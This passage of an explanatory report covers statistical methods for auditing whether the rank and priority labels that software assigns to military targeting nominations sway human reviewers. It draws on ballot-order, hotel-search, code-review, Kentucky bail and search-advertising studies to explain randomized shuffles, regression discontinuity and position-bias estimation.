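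In general elections, being listed first changed vote share by an average of 0.05 percentage points for Democrats and −0.06 for Republicans, neither distinguishable from zero. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, Democrats gained 1.9 points and Republicans 2.2. Candidates for the one nonpartisan office in the data gained about 2 points in general elections and 3.4 in primaries. Ho and Imai calculate that a different order might have changed the winner in as many as 12 percent of the primaries they examined. They attribute the pattern to the effort of learning about each candidate, since voters may settle for an early name when they don't have the information a party label gives.

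If reviewers behave similarly, the rank effect will be largest for nominations with thin or ambiguous files, and an average over all nominations could hide it. To look for this, an auditor can sort nominations by the amount of evidence in their files before the experiment starts. Ho and Imai also warn that voters may discount the order because California publicizes its lottery. Reviewers who know that a queue is shuffled may do the same.

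*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analyzed 166,036 hotel searches on the travel site Expedia between November 2012 and June 2013. The site showed results in random order for about a third of these searches and in its usual order of relevance for the rest. In the random lists, users opened hotels in the first five positions about 6 percentage points more often than comparable hotels below twentieth place, a large difference given that they opened only about 4 percent of the hotels displayed. Once a user had opened a hotel's page, the hotel's position in the list had no detectable effect on whether they booked it.

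In Expedia's order, by contrast, high-ranked hotels got both more clicks and more bookings per click. The likelier explanation for the extra bookings per click is that Expedia puts better hotels at the top, but someone who saw only these lists could have concluded that position also persuades people to book. Ursu does not quantify the difference because the data Expedia released overrepresents searches that ended in a booking. In her model of the random lists, a move of one position is worth $2.64, which the published article, *The Power of Rankings* (2018), revises to $1.92. Earlier studies without randomization had found values as high as $35.

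The Expedia result gives auditors a reason to record when a reviewer opens a file as well as what they decide. If rank affects only which files reviewers open, that would call for more time or shorter queues. If it affects their decisions about files they have opened, that would suggest they defer to the machine. However, opened hotels at the top and bottom of a list may not be equally good even after a random shuffle, because a hotel that someone opens in thirtieth place may have looked unusually attractive in the list. A reviewer, unlike a hotel guest, may also approve a file without opening it.

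Expedia also often placed advertisements for unnamed discounted hotels in positions 5, 11, 17 and 23. Each advertisement pushed the hotels below it down by one place without changing their order. Users were less likely to open a hotel that had been pushed down. Ursu attributes the drop to the extra effort of looking further, since the hotel's place relative to the others was the same. An auditor could run a similar experiment by inserting a blank row or a routine notice into some queues at random, which would move nominations down the screen without changing the machine's order.

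Code review is closer to the work of a targeting reviewer, because programmers inspect each changed file for faults and can object to as many as they like. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, began with records of 219,476 proposed changes in 138 Java projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Files that appeared earlier received more comments, even after adjustment for factors such as the number of added lines. Review tools commonly list files alphabetically, so confounding was less of a risk than in a ranked queue. However, the records could not show whether reviewers missed faults in the later files.

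Fregnan and colleagues ran an online experiment with 106 participants. They planted a different defect in each of two files and switched the files' positions between groups. Position did not affect whether participants found one of the defects. The odds of finding the other were 64 percent lower when its file came last. If half the participants would have found it in the first file, about 26 percent would have found it in the last. An audit that tested reviewers with only one kind of flawed nomination could therefore miss or exaggerate the effect of position.

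### Analyzing the results

The basic estimate is the difference in approval rates between two display positions. If reviewers approve 160 of 200 nominations when the software shows them in second position, and 130 of 200 comparable nominations in seventh, the estimated effect is 80 − 65 = 15 percentage points. Before trusting this estimate, the auditor should check that the draw worked by confirming that scores average about the same at every display position. In the online appendix to the published article, Ursu made this check on the Expedia data and found that star ratings, review scores and prices hardly varied with position in the random lists. Ho and Imai tested 23 of California's alphabets against 10,000 simulated sets and found no sign that officials had drawn the letters improperly.

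A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose an experiment covers eight queues and moves the second-ranked nomination to seventh place in four of them, chosen at random. Reviewers approve it in all four unchanged queues but in only one of the four altered ones, a gap of 75 percentage points. If position made no difference to any decision, the reviewers would have approved the same five nominations whichever queues were altered. Of the 70 ways to pick four queues out of eight, 10 would then have produced a gap of at least 75 points in one direction or the other. The probability of so large a gap by chance is therefore 10/70, or 14 percent, so the result is only weak evidence that position affected approvals.

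The test is valid only if the hypothetical draws follow the same procedure as the real one. In *Randomization Inference With Natural Experiments*, Ho and Imai based their test of California's 2003 recall election on the state's own lottery. The state randomly orders the alphabet once per election, and that single draw determines the order of names in all 80 districts. The first district uses the drawn order, and each following district moves the first name to the end.

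Ignoring this can produce a large false effect. Krosnick, Miller and Tichy reported in 2003 that George W. Bush gained more than 9 points in California's 2000 presidential vote from being listed first instead of last. With seven candidates on the ballot, rotation put him first in about every seventh district. Ho and Imai found that the share of registered Republicans fell across his ballot positions in almost exactly the same way as his vote, although ballot order could not have affected registration. When they compared first place with all the other places, the difference shrank to about 1 point and was not statistically significant. In a guide to ballot randomization, the Center for Civic Design (2025) still cites a 10-point advantage for Bush as the largest effect found.

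If an organization shuffles a list once each morning and gives rotated versions of it to 80 reviewers, the auditor has 80 queues but only one random draw a day. It is better to draw a new order for every queue, and to treat each queue, rather than each nomination, as one observation when calculating uncertainty.

Reviewers may also undo the random order by sorting the list themselves. Ursu cites data from a booking site other than Expedia, where users sorted or filtered the results in 32 percent of searches for Manhattan hotels. The Expedia data exclude such searches. An auditor who excluded re-sorted queues might remove the reviewers who depend most on the machine, since they are the ones who sorted the list to restore its order.

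When some reviewers re-sort shuffled queues, the remedy is to compare queues by the order the software assigned, whatever the reviewer did next. Suppose 30 percent of reviewers restore the machine's order whenever they get a shuffled queue, and shuffling lowers the approval of top-ranked nominations by 20 points among the rest. The comparison by assigned order will show a drop of 0.7 × 20 = 14 points. This is a valid estimate of what shuffling does in practice, but it understates the effect on reviewers who leave the order alone. Dividing 14 by 0.7 recovers the 20 points if shuffling had no effect on the reviewers who restored the machine's order beyond making them re-sort. The re-sorting is also worth reporting.

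### When one nomination affects another

All these calculations are simplest if the decision on one nomination doesn't depend on where the others are in the queue. Statisticians call such dependence interference, and it is hard to avoid in a queue. A mediocre nomination may look worse after a strong one than after a weak one. If a nomination takes a long time, the reviewer may hurry through the next.

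A full shuffle averages over these influences because each nomination follows a randomly chosen one. But the result then describes shuffled queues. In machine order, the fourth nomination always follows three with higher scores, which seldom happens in a shuffled queue. Swapping neighboring nominations keeps the queue closer to its real order.

An auditor can use a full shuffle to test directly for interference. Among nominations shown in fifth place, the shuffle randomly puts some after a high-scoring nomination and others after a low-scoring one. If approval rates differ between these groups, the preceding nomination affects the decision. Comparing nominations that follow an approval with those that follow a rejection would be a poorer test, because a run of approvals may only mean that the reviewer is lenient.

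Limits on the number of approvals create stronger interference. If a reviewer has aircraft for only three strikes, moving nomination D up the list may get it approved instead of E. D's approval rate rises and E's falls, so the auditor finds a rank effect even though the total number of approvals is fixed. The effect is real for the people near D and E, but it doesn't mean that showing every nomination more prominently would increase the number of strikes. Elections and hotel searches always involve this kind of competition, because a voter picks one candidate and a traveler usually books one room, so the size of their effects can't be applied to a queue in which reviewers may approve everything.

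Interference can also carry over between sessions. A reviewer who has worked with the machine's ranks for months may have learned what it favors and apply the same preferences when the ranks are hidden, which would make the measured effect too small. In the Wisconsin trial, Imai and colleagues analyzed only each person's first arrest, so that a score the judge had seen in an earlier case could not influence a later decision about the same person. Earlier scores could still have influenced how the judge thinks about cases in general. Assigning whole weeks or whole teams to one version of the display reduces spillover between queues but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

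### The objection to shuffling live decisions

A worse search result wastes a few seconds of a user's time, but a shuffle in a targeting queue could delay a decision about a launcher that is about to fire. It could also cause a wrongful approval. If reviewers favor whatever is at the top, moving a weak nomination there makes its approval more likely, and someone may die because of a random draw. Neither the reviewers nor the people near the target have agreed to take part in the experiment.

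A defender of the experiment can reply that any rank effect is already causing such errors, and that nobody will find them without an experiment. This is a good argument for measuring the effect somehow, but a weaker one for a full shuffle, because the machine's order presumably contains some information, and discarding it could cause more errors during the experiment.

Smaller interventions reduce the harm. In a queue of 40 nominations at a minute each, a full shuffle delays the top nomination by almost 20 minutes on average, and a neighbor swap by one minute at most. The organization can also remove urgent nominations before the draw under a rule fixed in advance, though the experiment then doesn't measure how reviewers handle urgent cases. Swaps within a tier, well below the top, should delay few important nominations. Wang and colleagues found no detectable harm from lower swaps, which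 is encouraging, but they studied people searching their own email. A second person could examine every approval from an altered queue before anyone acts on it. The reviewer should not know which queues get this check, or they may review those queues more carefully.

The Wisconsin trial shows that a public institution can randomize what a decision-maker sees in live cases with serious consequences. The judge heard every case and received the ordinary evidence, but half the cases lacked an additional score. Hiding the machine's assessment in a targeting queue would be more disruptive, because the ranking also determines what the reviewer looks at first.

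Exercises put no lives at risk. Reviewers can use the real software to assess invented nominations, which the experimenter can shuffle freely. In a replay, the software instead shows nominations from closed cases, with the evidence as it stood at the time, to reviewers who had no part in the original decisions. Real files are likely to be messier and more ambiguous than invented ones, which matters if rank mainly affects borderline nominations. The organization must remove later information, such as a report on the strike, and exclude cases that reviewers may have heard about.

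### Whether replay predicts live behavior

Reviewers in a replay know that nobody will be hurt and that someone is studying them. They might read every file to make a good impression, which would shrink the rank effect, or click through carelessly because nothing depends on it. Ho and Imai preferred real elections to laboratory experiments because of similar doubts. Imai and colleagues note that earlier research on risk scores and judges relied on observational data or hypothetical survey cases.

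An organization can test whether its replay is realistic by replaying some queues in the original machine order and comparing the results with the live log. If live reviewers left 20 percent of files unopened and replay reviewers opened them all, the replay has changed the behavior that the audit is meant to examine. Similar opening rates, reading times and approval rates would suggest that the replay is realistic but wouldn't prove it, because the live team could open the files and still decide by position, as B does, while the replay team decides by the evidence.

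A stronger test compares the rank effects themselves. The organization runs the mildest acceptable experiment on live queues, such as swapping neighbors within a tier, and makes the same swaps in the replay with similar nominations, reviewers and time limits. If a one-place move changes approval by 4 points in live work and by 1 point in the replay, the replay understates the effect, and a small effect in a full replay shuffle should not reassure the auditor. If the two agree within a reasonably narrow margin, the auditor has some reason to rely on the replay for larger moves that nobody should try live. Doing so is still an extrapolation, because a reviewer could respond to one-place moves the same way in both settings but respond differently in each to a move from first place to fortieth.

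If even neighbor swaps are unacceptable, the organization can vary the replay, for example by tightening the time limit or not telling reviewers that the study is about rank. An effect that persists across these versions is more likely to exist in live work. If an effect appears only when reviewers have ten seconds per file, it matters only if live reviewers are equally rushed, which the organization can check using the timestamps in the live log.

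## Comparisons at the boundary between priority tiers

An organization that can't shuffle live queues may be able to use its old logs for something close to an experiment. In the invented queue from the first section, the reviewer approved nomination D, which scored just above the boundary of the "high priority" tier, and rejected E, which scored just below it. This pair alone doesn't show that the label mattered, because E's file may have been weaker. But across thousands of nominations, those just above the boundary should have only slightly more merit than those just below it, so a large difference in approval rates would suggest that the label influenced reviewers. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

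### Measuring the jump

Suppose another system scores nominations from 0 to 100 and labels those with 80 or more "high priority". Let A(s) be the approval rate for nominations with score s. The auditor wants the difference between the limits of A(s) on the two sides of the cutoff:

jump = lim(s↓80) A(s) − lim(s↑80) A(s)

If the approval rate approaches 91 percent as scores fall toward the cutoff of 80, and 78 percent as they rise toward it, the jump is 13 percentage points. This is the label's average effect on approval at the cutoff, provided that approval would otherwise have changed smoothly with the score there. Merit can rise with the score as long as it doesn't jump at 80. Average queue position doesn't jump there either, since over many queues nominations scoring 79.9 and 80.1 have about the same number of others above them. The 13 points therefore don't include the effect of appearing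 one place higher.

*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) points out that the outcome varies with the score in most such designs, so the auditor can't simply subtract one average from another as in a randomized experiment. Suppose approval rises by 0.6 points per point of score above 80 and by 0.8 below it, and scores are evenly spread.

| Scores compared | Average approval above 80 | Average approval below 80 | Difference |
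|---|---|---|---|
| 79 to 81 | 91.3% | 77.6% | 13.7 points |
| 75 to 85 | 92.5% | 76.0% | 16.5 points |
| 70 to 90 | 94.0% | 74.0% | 20.0 points |

The true jump is 13 points in every row. The rest comes from the slope.

Local linear fitting removes the slope by drawing a separate straight line through the data on each side and comparing the lines where they meet the cutoff. With H equal to 1 for scores of 80 or more and 0 otherwise, the auditor fits

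approval = α + τH + β(s − 80) + γH(s − 80)

to nominations within a chosen distance of the cutoff, called the bandwidth. Here α is 78, β is 0.8, γ is −0.2, and τ is the jump of 13. A wide bandwidth takes in more nominations, but a straight line may fit them badly if approval follows a curve. A narrow one reduces this bias and leaves more noise. The lines also cost precision, because a line is least certain at the edge of its data. With evenly spread scores, the standard error at the cutoff is about twice that of a plain average of the same nominations.

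An automatic procedure can keep the auditor from choosing the bandwidth that gives the most striking result. Kalyanam and Narayanan (2013) describe one in a patent application, *Method and System for Measuring the Effectiveness of Search Advertising*. For each candidate bandwidth, the analyst leaves out each observation in turn, fits the lines to the others and predicts the missing outcome. The analyst then picks the bandwidth with the smallest total squared error. Reporting the jump at several other bandwidths shows how much its size depends on that choice.

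The calculation changes if the label doesn't follow the score exactly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the standard design assumes crossing the threshold determines the treatment, and that a "fuzzy" version covers cases in which it doesn't. An officer's power to relabel nominations makes the design fuzzy, but a reviewer's freedom to ignore the label doesn't, because the label is the treatment and the approval is the outcome. Suppose 85 percent of nominations just above 80 and 20 percent of those just below carry the label. Crossing the cutoff then changes the label for only 65 percent of nominations, and the label's effect on them is 13 ÷ 0.65 = 20 points. This holds if the cutoff affects approval only through the label and no officer labels a nomination just because it fell short of 80.

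### Checking that only the label changes

An auditor can test for differences in merit by repeating the fit with other traits, such as the number of sources or the age of the imagery, in place of approval. These traits should change smoothly across 80. If the number of sources jumps there, the nominations above 80 were probably already stronger. With 20 traits, one is likely to show a significant jump by chance at the usual 5 percent level, so the auditor should choose the important ones in advance. Reading time doesn't belong in this check because the label may change it, but a jump in reading time would be a clue to how the label affects reviewers.

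*Regression Discontinuity Design under Self-selection* (2019) gives an example of a failed check. A search engine showed an advertisement in its second sponsored position if its search score, based partly on the advertiser's bid, exceeded 15.17. The average bid also jumped at that score. Advertisers with low-quality ads and a high willingness to pay were bidding more to exceed the cutoff, so the ads on either side of it weren't comparable.

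Analysts could do the same with nominations. Suppose 100 nominations would score just above 80 and 100 just below, and reviewers would approve 80 percent of each group whatever the label. An analyst who knows which files are strong picks 30 from the lower group that reviewers would approve anyway, adds a source to each, and reruns the model, which raises their scores above 80. The upper group now has 110 approvals out of 130, or 85 percent, and the lower group has 50 out of 70, or 71 percent. The auditor finds a jump of 13 percentage points even though the label has no effect.

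A density test can catch nudged scores by comparing how many nominations fall just above and just below the cutoff. If scores were spread evenly around it, a split of 130 to 70 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The test can miss nudges in both directions, such as when equal numbers of strong nominations move up and weak ones move down. Logs showing who edited a nomination and its scores before and after the edit are better evidence. If the original scores survive, the auditor can use them in a fuzzy regression discontinuity design.

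The auditor tests the fitting method by looking for jumps at false cutoffs, scores such as 70 or 90 where the label doesn't change. Each test uses only data from one side of 80 so that the real jump doesn't distort the result. Jumps of 10 points at several false cutoffs would suggest that the lines fit poorly or that the data are very noisy, and the 13-point jump at 80 would then deserve little weight.

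### Coarse scores, thin data and movable boundaries

The limits in the definition assume that scores can get arbitrarily close to 80. If the system rounds scores to the nearest five, the closest values are 80 and 75. At a slope of 0.8 points of approval per point of score, nominations at those two scores would differ by 4 points of approval even without any label. The auditor has to use the fitted lines to extrapolate across the gap between the scores, and adding more nominations at 75 doesn't make it smaller. The software may keep an unrounded score in its internal records. If it doesn't, the organization could randomly assign the label to future nominations that score exactly 80, which would be a real experiment on nominations of nearly equal merit.

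There may be too few nominations near the boundary for a useful comparison. Some models give mostly very high or very low scores, so a log of 50,000 nominations might have only 40 with scores between 78 and 82. The auditor can combine months or teams, or widen the bandwidth and rely more on the fitted lines. Old scores may also be missing because the software stored only the label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* warns that comparisons at a boundary can require additional data collection to record past scores.

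A boundary that someone sets after seeing the queue can invalidate the comparison. Suppose a commander looks at the list each morning and puts the line just under the last nomination that seems worth a strike. The nominations just above and below the line then differ in how good the commander judged them to be. Subtracting each day's boundary from the scores and pooling the days doesn't fix this. The auditor should drop such days, or use only boundary changes that someone made for unrelated reasons before the scores came in.

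Rank is a poor substitute for score as the running variable, the number compared with a cutoff to decide the treatment. A fixed score cutoff can fall at different ranks in different queues. Even if the software always labels exactly the top ten, the tenth and eleventh nominations may score 80.1 and 79.9 in one queue and 88 and 61 in the next. Both pairs are one rank apart, but only the first is close enough in score for a fair comparison. Ranks are also whole numbers, so collecting more data never yields nominations ranked between ten and eleven.

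Researchers sometimes use rank when a rule refers to it. *Varying reference-point salience* (2025) compares ski jumpers on either side of a cutoff between pre-event ranks 30 and 31. The automatically chosen bandwidth covers ranks 25 to 36, so each side has six distinct values for fitting a line. An auditor with access to the scores can do better by using the gap between each nomination's score and the score on the other side of the boundary.

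### When more than a label changes at the boundary

Organizations often attach other rules to a tier. Nominations scoring 80 or more may go to a more senior reviewer, have a shorter deadline or require a written reason for rejection. A reviewer who takes a break between tiers sees the last "high priority" nominations when tired and the first "standard" ones when rested. If the screen shows scores, the gap between 79 and 80 may also look larger than the gap between 78 and 79. Any of these could change approval at the score where the label changes, and a check of the nominations' own traits might not reveal it.

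If the other rules are older than the label, the auditor can remove their effect by subtracting the jump in approval at 80 before the label was introduced from the jump afterward. Suppose the senior reviewers have always handled scores of 80 or more, and approval jumped at 80 by 4 points before the software displayed any label and by 13 points afterward. The estimated effect of the label is 13 − 4 = 9 points.

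This works only if other differences between the two sides of the boundary stayed the same when the label was introduced. If the organization also shortened the deadline for "high priority" nominations, or a stricter senior reviewer left that month, the 9 points include the effect of that change. If the label affects senior reviewers but would not have affected junior ones, the 9 points measure only its effect on senior reviewers. Changes that affect both sides of 80 equally, such as a general order to approve fewer strikes, mostly cancel out.

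The subtraction also adds uncertainty. If the standard errors are 3 points for the later jump and 4 points for the earlier one, the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about −1 to 19 points, so the data would be compatible with no effect.

*Difference-in-Discontinuities* (Picchetti, Pinto and Shinoki, 2024) sets out the formal assumptions, a test for one of them, and ways to check how far violations could change the result. The paper applies these to a 2016 study by Grembi and colleagues on relaxing fiscal rules, and most of that study's qualitative conclusions hold up. An auditor could use the same kind of sensitivity analysis to estimate how much the effect of routing would need to have changed to account for all 9 points.

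### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this method to study how a machine's recommendations affect judges. The data cover about 131,000 Kentucky cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Court officers added up points for the answers to 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history, to get a risk score from 0 to 24. They phoned the judge and described the risk only as low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). The judge then usually decided within minutes whether to require money for the defendant's release.

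In June 2011, a state law began recommending release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The method for calculating the risk score didn't change, so the law added a recommendation to an existing prediction. About 90 percent of cases qualified for the lenient recommendation, although judges had previously granted lenient bail in only 32 percent of all cases.

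After the law took effect, judges granted lenient bail in 16 percent of cases with a score of 14, just on the high side of the boundary, and 12.7 percentage points more often just on the moderate side. An auditor cannot credit that whole increase, about 80 percent, to the recommendation, because the risk label also changed from "moderate" to "high" at the boundary and the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction rose from about 40 to 60 percent. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points after rounding, an increase of roughly 40 percent over the 16 percent baseline. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, puts the increase near the cutoff at 50 percent, based on a September 2024 draft of the study.

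The law also required officers to discuss the risk level with the judge, which had previously been optional. If some judges had decided without hearing it before then, the earlier jump would understate the label's effect, and the 6.2 points would include part of that effect. Albright estimated how often this happened using the other boundary, between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides and only the label differed.

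| Boundary | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

If every judge heard the risk level after the law, and judges responded to it the same way before, they used it in 7.9 ÷ 9.9, or about 80 percent, of earlier cases. Let R be the effect of the recommendation and L the effect of the label at the moderate-high boundary. In the other 20 percent of cases, the law introduced both the label and the recommendation, so 6.2 = R + 0.2L. The earlier jump of 6.5 points was 0.8L plus the effect of the extra felony convictions. Neither part should be negative, so L is at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8 = 8.1 points. R is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which Albright reports as a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient bail.

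These bounds assume the 80 percent is exact, but it comes from less than three months of data from before the law. The 2.0-point difference behind it isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. If judges had used the risk level in only half of the earlier cases, the same algebra would give an upper bound of 13 points for L and a lower bound of about zero for R. A separate comparison by Albright makes that less likely. It looks at people arrested for misdemeanors with a risk score of 0, for whom the words "low risk" gave the judge almost no new information. Lenient bail for this group rose by about 15 points relative to high-risk cases, from a base of 66 percent.

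Albright attributes the effect to liability. If recommendations only conveyed predictions, they should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level. But a judge who releases someone on the law's recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if that person commits a crime. In the model from the first section, sharing blame lowers the loss from a wrong approval, and a "high priority" label might do the same for a targeting reviewer.

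The results fit this account but don't rule out others. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the law, or because overriding it required a reason, however short. The size of the effect in a targeting cell is also uncertain. The Kentucky judges handled separate cases without a ranked queue and received advice on what to decide, whereas a priority label may indicate only what to look at first.

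Albright also cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used mistakes in calculating sentencing guidelines to show that erroneously high or low recommendations changed sentences. If a software fault has ever put nominations in the wrong tier, an auditor could compare them with correctly labeled nominations that have the same scores.

### Near-ties between neighboring ranks

Most neighboring nominations have the same label, but an auditor can still apply the idea to them by setting the cutoff at a tie between their scores. Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), in *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, did this for ads on Google. Google ordered the ads by AdRank, the advertiser's bid multiplied by a quality score. For two ads in adjacent positions, the running variable is an ad's AdRank minus its neighbor's, and the cutoff is zero. Ads just above zero barely won the higher position,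 and those just below barely lost it.

According to the patent application, advertisers could not easily arrange to be on the winning side because they didn't know their competitors' AdRanks. The auction also charged the winner only slightly more than it needed to beat the next bid, so advertisers had little reason to aim for a narrow win. The researchers could calculate the gaps because one retailer had bought three competitors and held all four companies' records from a period when they still advertised independently. Kalyanam and Narayanan started with 23.7 million daily observations and kept 330,336, mainly because they needed two of these companies in neighboring positions with complete scores for both. An armed force that stores every score in its queues wouldn't lose data for this reason.

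Simple comparisons of average clicks suggested very large position effects. Comparing near-ties showed much smaller effects, and only at some positions. In an interview with Zimmerman (*Sridhar Narayanan*, 2015), Narayanan says the effects were sometimes a third or a quarter as large as the correlations suggested. Ads in the top positions got about 20 percent more clicks than those directly below them, but moving from third to second place added none. Moving from sixth to fifth added 16.7 percent and from seventh to sixth 19.5 percent, while moving from eighth to seventh made no difference. *Performative Power* (2022) gives the study's effect of first over second position as 0.0048 clicks per impression, or about one extra click per 208 impressions.

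The unevenness probably has to do with the page layout, since users had to scroll to see positions five to eight. An auditor should therefore estimate each step separately and pay particular attention to the last nomination visible before a reviewer has to scroll. Position also mattered more for smaller advertisers and for consumers with little experience of the advertiser. Similarly, Ho and Imai found larger ballot-order effects when voters had no party label to guide them.

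For a targeting queue, the auditor would collect pairs of neighboring nominations whose scores differ by less than, say, 0.1 and compare approval rates for the upper and lower ones. Suppose there are 1,000 such pairs at ranks 4 and 5, and reviewers approve 750 of the upper nominations and 710 of the lower ones. The estimated effect of the higher rank is 4 percentage points. An experiment that swapped the neighbors would give roughly the same estimate, but it would require altering a live queue. Both nominations in a pair come from the same session and usually the same reviewer, so differences between busy and quiet days cancel out.

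The software must break near-ties by something unrelated to merit. If it gives extra weight to moving vehicles whenever two scores are close, the higher-ranked nominations will differ systematically from the lower-ranked ones. Pairs that straddle a tier boundary need a separate analysis because the two nominations differ in tier label as well as rank.

### Away from the cutoff

A jump of 13 points at a score of 80 applies only to nominations with scores near 80. Reviewers may approve a nomination with a score of 97 whatever its label because the evidence is overwhelming, and reject one with a score of 40 because the evidence is weak. The effect could also be larger away from the boundary. Albright estimated effects at other scores by comparing the change in lenient bail over time at each low or moderate score with the change in high-risk cases. The estimated increases ranged from about 10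 to 20 points. This method assumes that the groups would have followed parallel trends without the law, which is a stronger assumption than the comparison at the boundary requires.

Near-ties are also unusual. *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (2022) compares its own estimate, which covers a wider range of ads, with Hermle and Martini's study of near-ties between the top two ads. The effect was larger for near-ties, as one might expect, since position is more likely to matter when two ads are equally relevant. An auditor who applied the effect from nearly tied nominations to every adjacent pair could overestimate the influence of rank.

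The jump at 80 also does not predict what would happen if the organization moved the boundary to 60. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a decision-maker with limited capacity who follows the algorithm less often as it flags more cases. A lower boundary would put the label on more nominations, and if targeting reviewers behave the same way, the label would have less effect on each one. The model is theoretical, and Raji and Liu illustrate it with simulations based on the Dane County data.

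The tier comparison also misses order effects inside a tier. A reviewer might ignore labels and evidence, and become 2 percentage points less likely to approve a nomination with each place down the queue. The approval rate would fall steadily across the tier boundary, so the estimated jump there would be zero, even though moving a nomination from first place to twentieth would lower its chance of approval by 38 points. A comparison of near-ties would show the 2-point effect of each place if the log were large enough to detect it.

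## Estimating rank effects from logs with search-engine methods

Comparisons at tier boundaries and near-ties measure the effect of rank only for nominations with particular scores. Search companies need the effect of every position, because they use clicks to train their ranking software. A result at the bottom of the page may get few clicks because it is irrelevant or because few people looked that far down, and software trained on raw clicks would leave it there in either case. Researchers have several ways to separate these explanations using ordinary logs. An auditor can adapt them to approvals, but has to allow for default approvals.

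### The position-based model

Most of these methods start from the position-based model, which Wang and colleagues also used for their random swaps:

P(click on result i at position k) = θ_k × γ_i

θ_k is the propensity, the chance that a user examines position k. γ_i is the relevance of result i, the chance that a user who examines it clicks on it. If users examine half the results at position 5, and would click on 60 percent of these results after examining them, they click on 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent. The model assumes that propensity depends only on the position, and relevance only on the query and the result.

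Engineers who know the propensities can correct the training data with inverse propensity weighting. A click at a position that users examine a quarter of the time then counts four times as much as one at a position they always examine. Engineers need only the ratios between propensities, because doubling every weight leaves the training result unchanged.

In an approval queue, γ_i becomes the chance that a reviewer who examines nomination i approves it. The model then fits only reviewers who reject everything they don't examine. The next few examples assume such a reviewer.

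A random swap gives the ratio of two propensities. Suppose the software leaves the top nomination in first place in half the queues, chosen at random, and moves it to position k in the rest. The average relevance, γ̄, is the same in both groups, so the expected approval rates are θ_1γ̄ in first place and θ_kγ̄ in position k. Dividing the rate in position k by the rate in first place cancels γ̄ and leaves θ_k/θ_1. If reviewers approve 72 percent in first place and 48 percent in position k, they examine position k two-thirds as often as first place. The swap doesn't give the propensities themselves, because a 72 percent approval rate could mean that θ_1 is 0.9 and γ̄ is 0.8, or that θ_1 is 0.8 and γ̄ is 0.9.

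### Using differences between software versions

In *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2019) estimate these ratios without deliberate swaps, using a method they call intervention harvesting. Companies often run several versions of their ranking software, and two versions may put the same result in different positions. If queries are assigned to versions at random, which of those positions the result appears in is also random.

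To compare positions 2 and 7, an auditor would collect every nomination that one version ranks second and another ranks seventh. The reviewer needs to see each nomination only once, because the auditor can find its other rank by running the other version on the stored queue. The organization must therefore keep old versions working, along with the data they used.

This invented example shows why the calculation needs weights. The software randomly assigns 300 queues to version 1 and 100 to version 2. Each queue contains a strong nomination and a weak one. Version 1 ranks the strong one second and the weak one seventh, and version 2 swaps them. Reviewers examine every nomination in second place and half of those in seventh. They approve 80 percent of the strong nominations they examine and 40 percent of the weak ones.

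| | Approved in second place | Approved in seventh place |
|---|---|---|
| Strong nominations | 240 of 300 | 40 of 100 |
| Weak nominations | 40 of 100 | 60 of 300 |
| Total | 280 of 400 (70%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

Dividing the totals gives 25/70 = 0.36, but the true propensity ratio is 0.5. The estimate is too low because version 1 handled most of the queues and put the strong nominations second. Agarwal and colleagues instead divide each click by the number of times the item would appear at that position, given how often each version ran. Second place then gets 240/300 + 40/100 = 1.2 and seventh place gets 40/100 + 60/300 = 0.6, which gives the correct ratio of 0.5. In general, the expected weighted total at position k is θ_k times the total relevance of the collected items. That relevance is the same for both positions, so it cancels in the ratio, as it does in a swap.

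A queue of 20 has 190 pairs of positions, some of which may share very few nominations. The AllPairs estimator, also from Agarwal and colleagues, uses all the pairs at once. It fits one propensity for each position and one average relevance for each pair to best match the recorded clicks and non-clicks. In their simulations, multiplying the ratios between neighboring positions required at least ten times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

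They tested the method on the full-text search engine of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, from May to August 1, 2018. The engine randomly assigned each of about 53,000 queries to one of three ranking programs. For about half the queries, it also swapped the first result with one at a randomly chosen position between 1 and 21. The propensities estimated by harvesting followed much the same curve as those from the swaps, mostly fell within the 95 percent confidence interval of the swap estimates, and were more precise. The three programs agreed on the position of only 7 percent of the documents, so almost every document contributed to a comparison.

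Versions of a targeting model may be more alike than that. Agarwal and colleagues also tested harvesting on Google Drive, where an experiment had randomly assigned users to the existing ranking software or a new version. The data covered 877,689 queries over two weeks in April 2018. Both versions gave the same top five results for 75 percent of the queries. Even when the lists differed, about three-quarters of the results kept their position. The comparison between first and fifth place used only 244 results, while the one between fourth and fifth used 92,343. The harvested propensities were still close to those from an experiment that swapped neighboring results, although that experiment ran at a different time and with different ranking software.

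These tests show that harvesting can replace swaps in search, but not that the position-based model describes approvals, because the swap estimates use the same model. Still, an organization already testing a new version of its ranking model could randomly assign queues to the old and new versions. This is easier to defend than shuffling, since reviewers would always see an order that one of the versions recommends.

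### Updates during a campaign

Intervention harvesting requires that the choice of version not depend on the cases. Random assignment guarantees this. More often, an organization replaces one version with another, and the auditor has to compare queues from before and after the change. Agarwal and colleagues warn that for this comparison, the queries and users must stay much the same over time. Fang, Agarwal and Joachims (2019), in *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation*, make the same assumption when they use data from successive versions.

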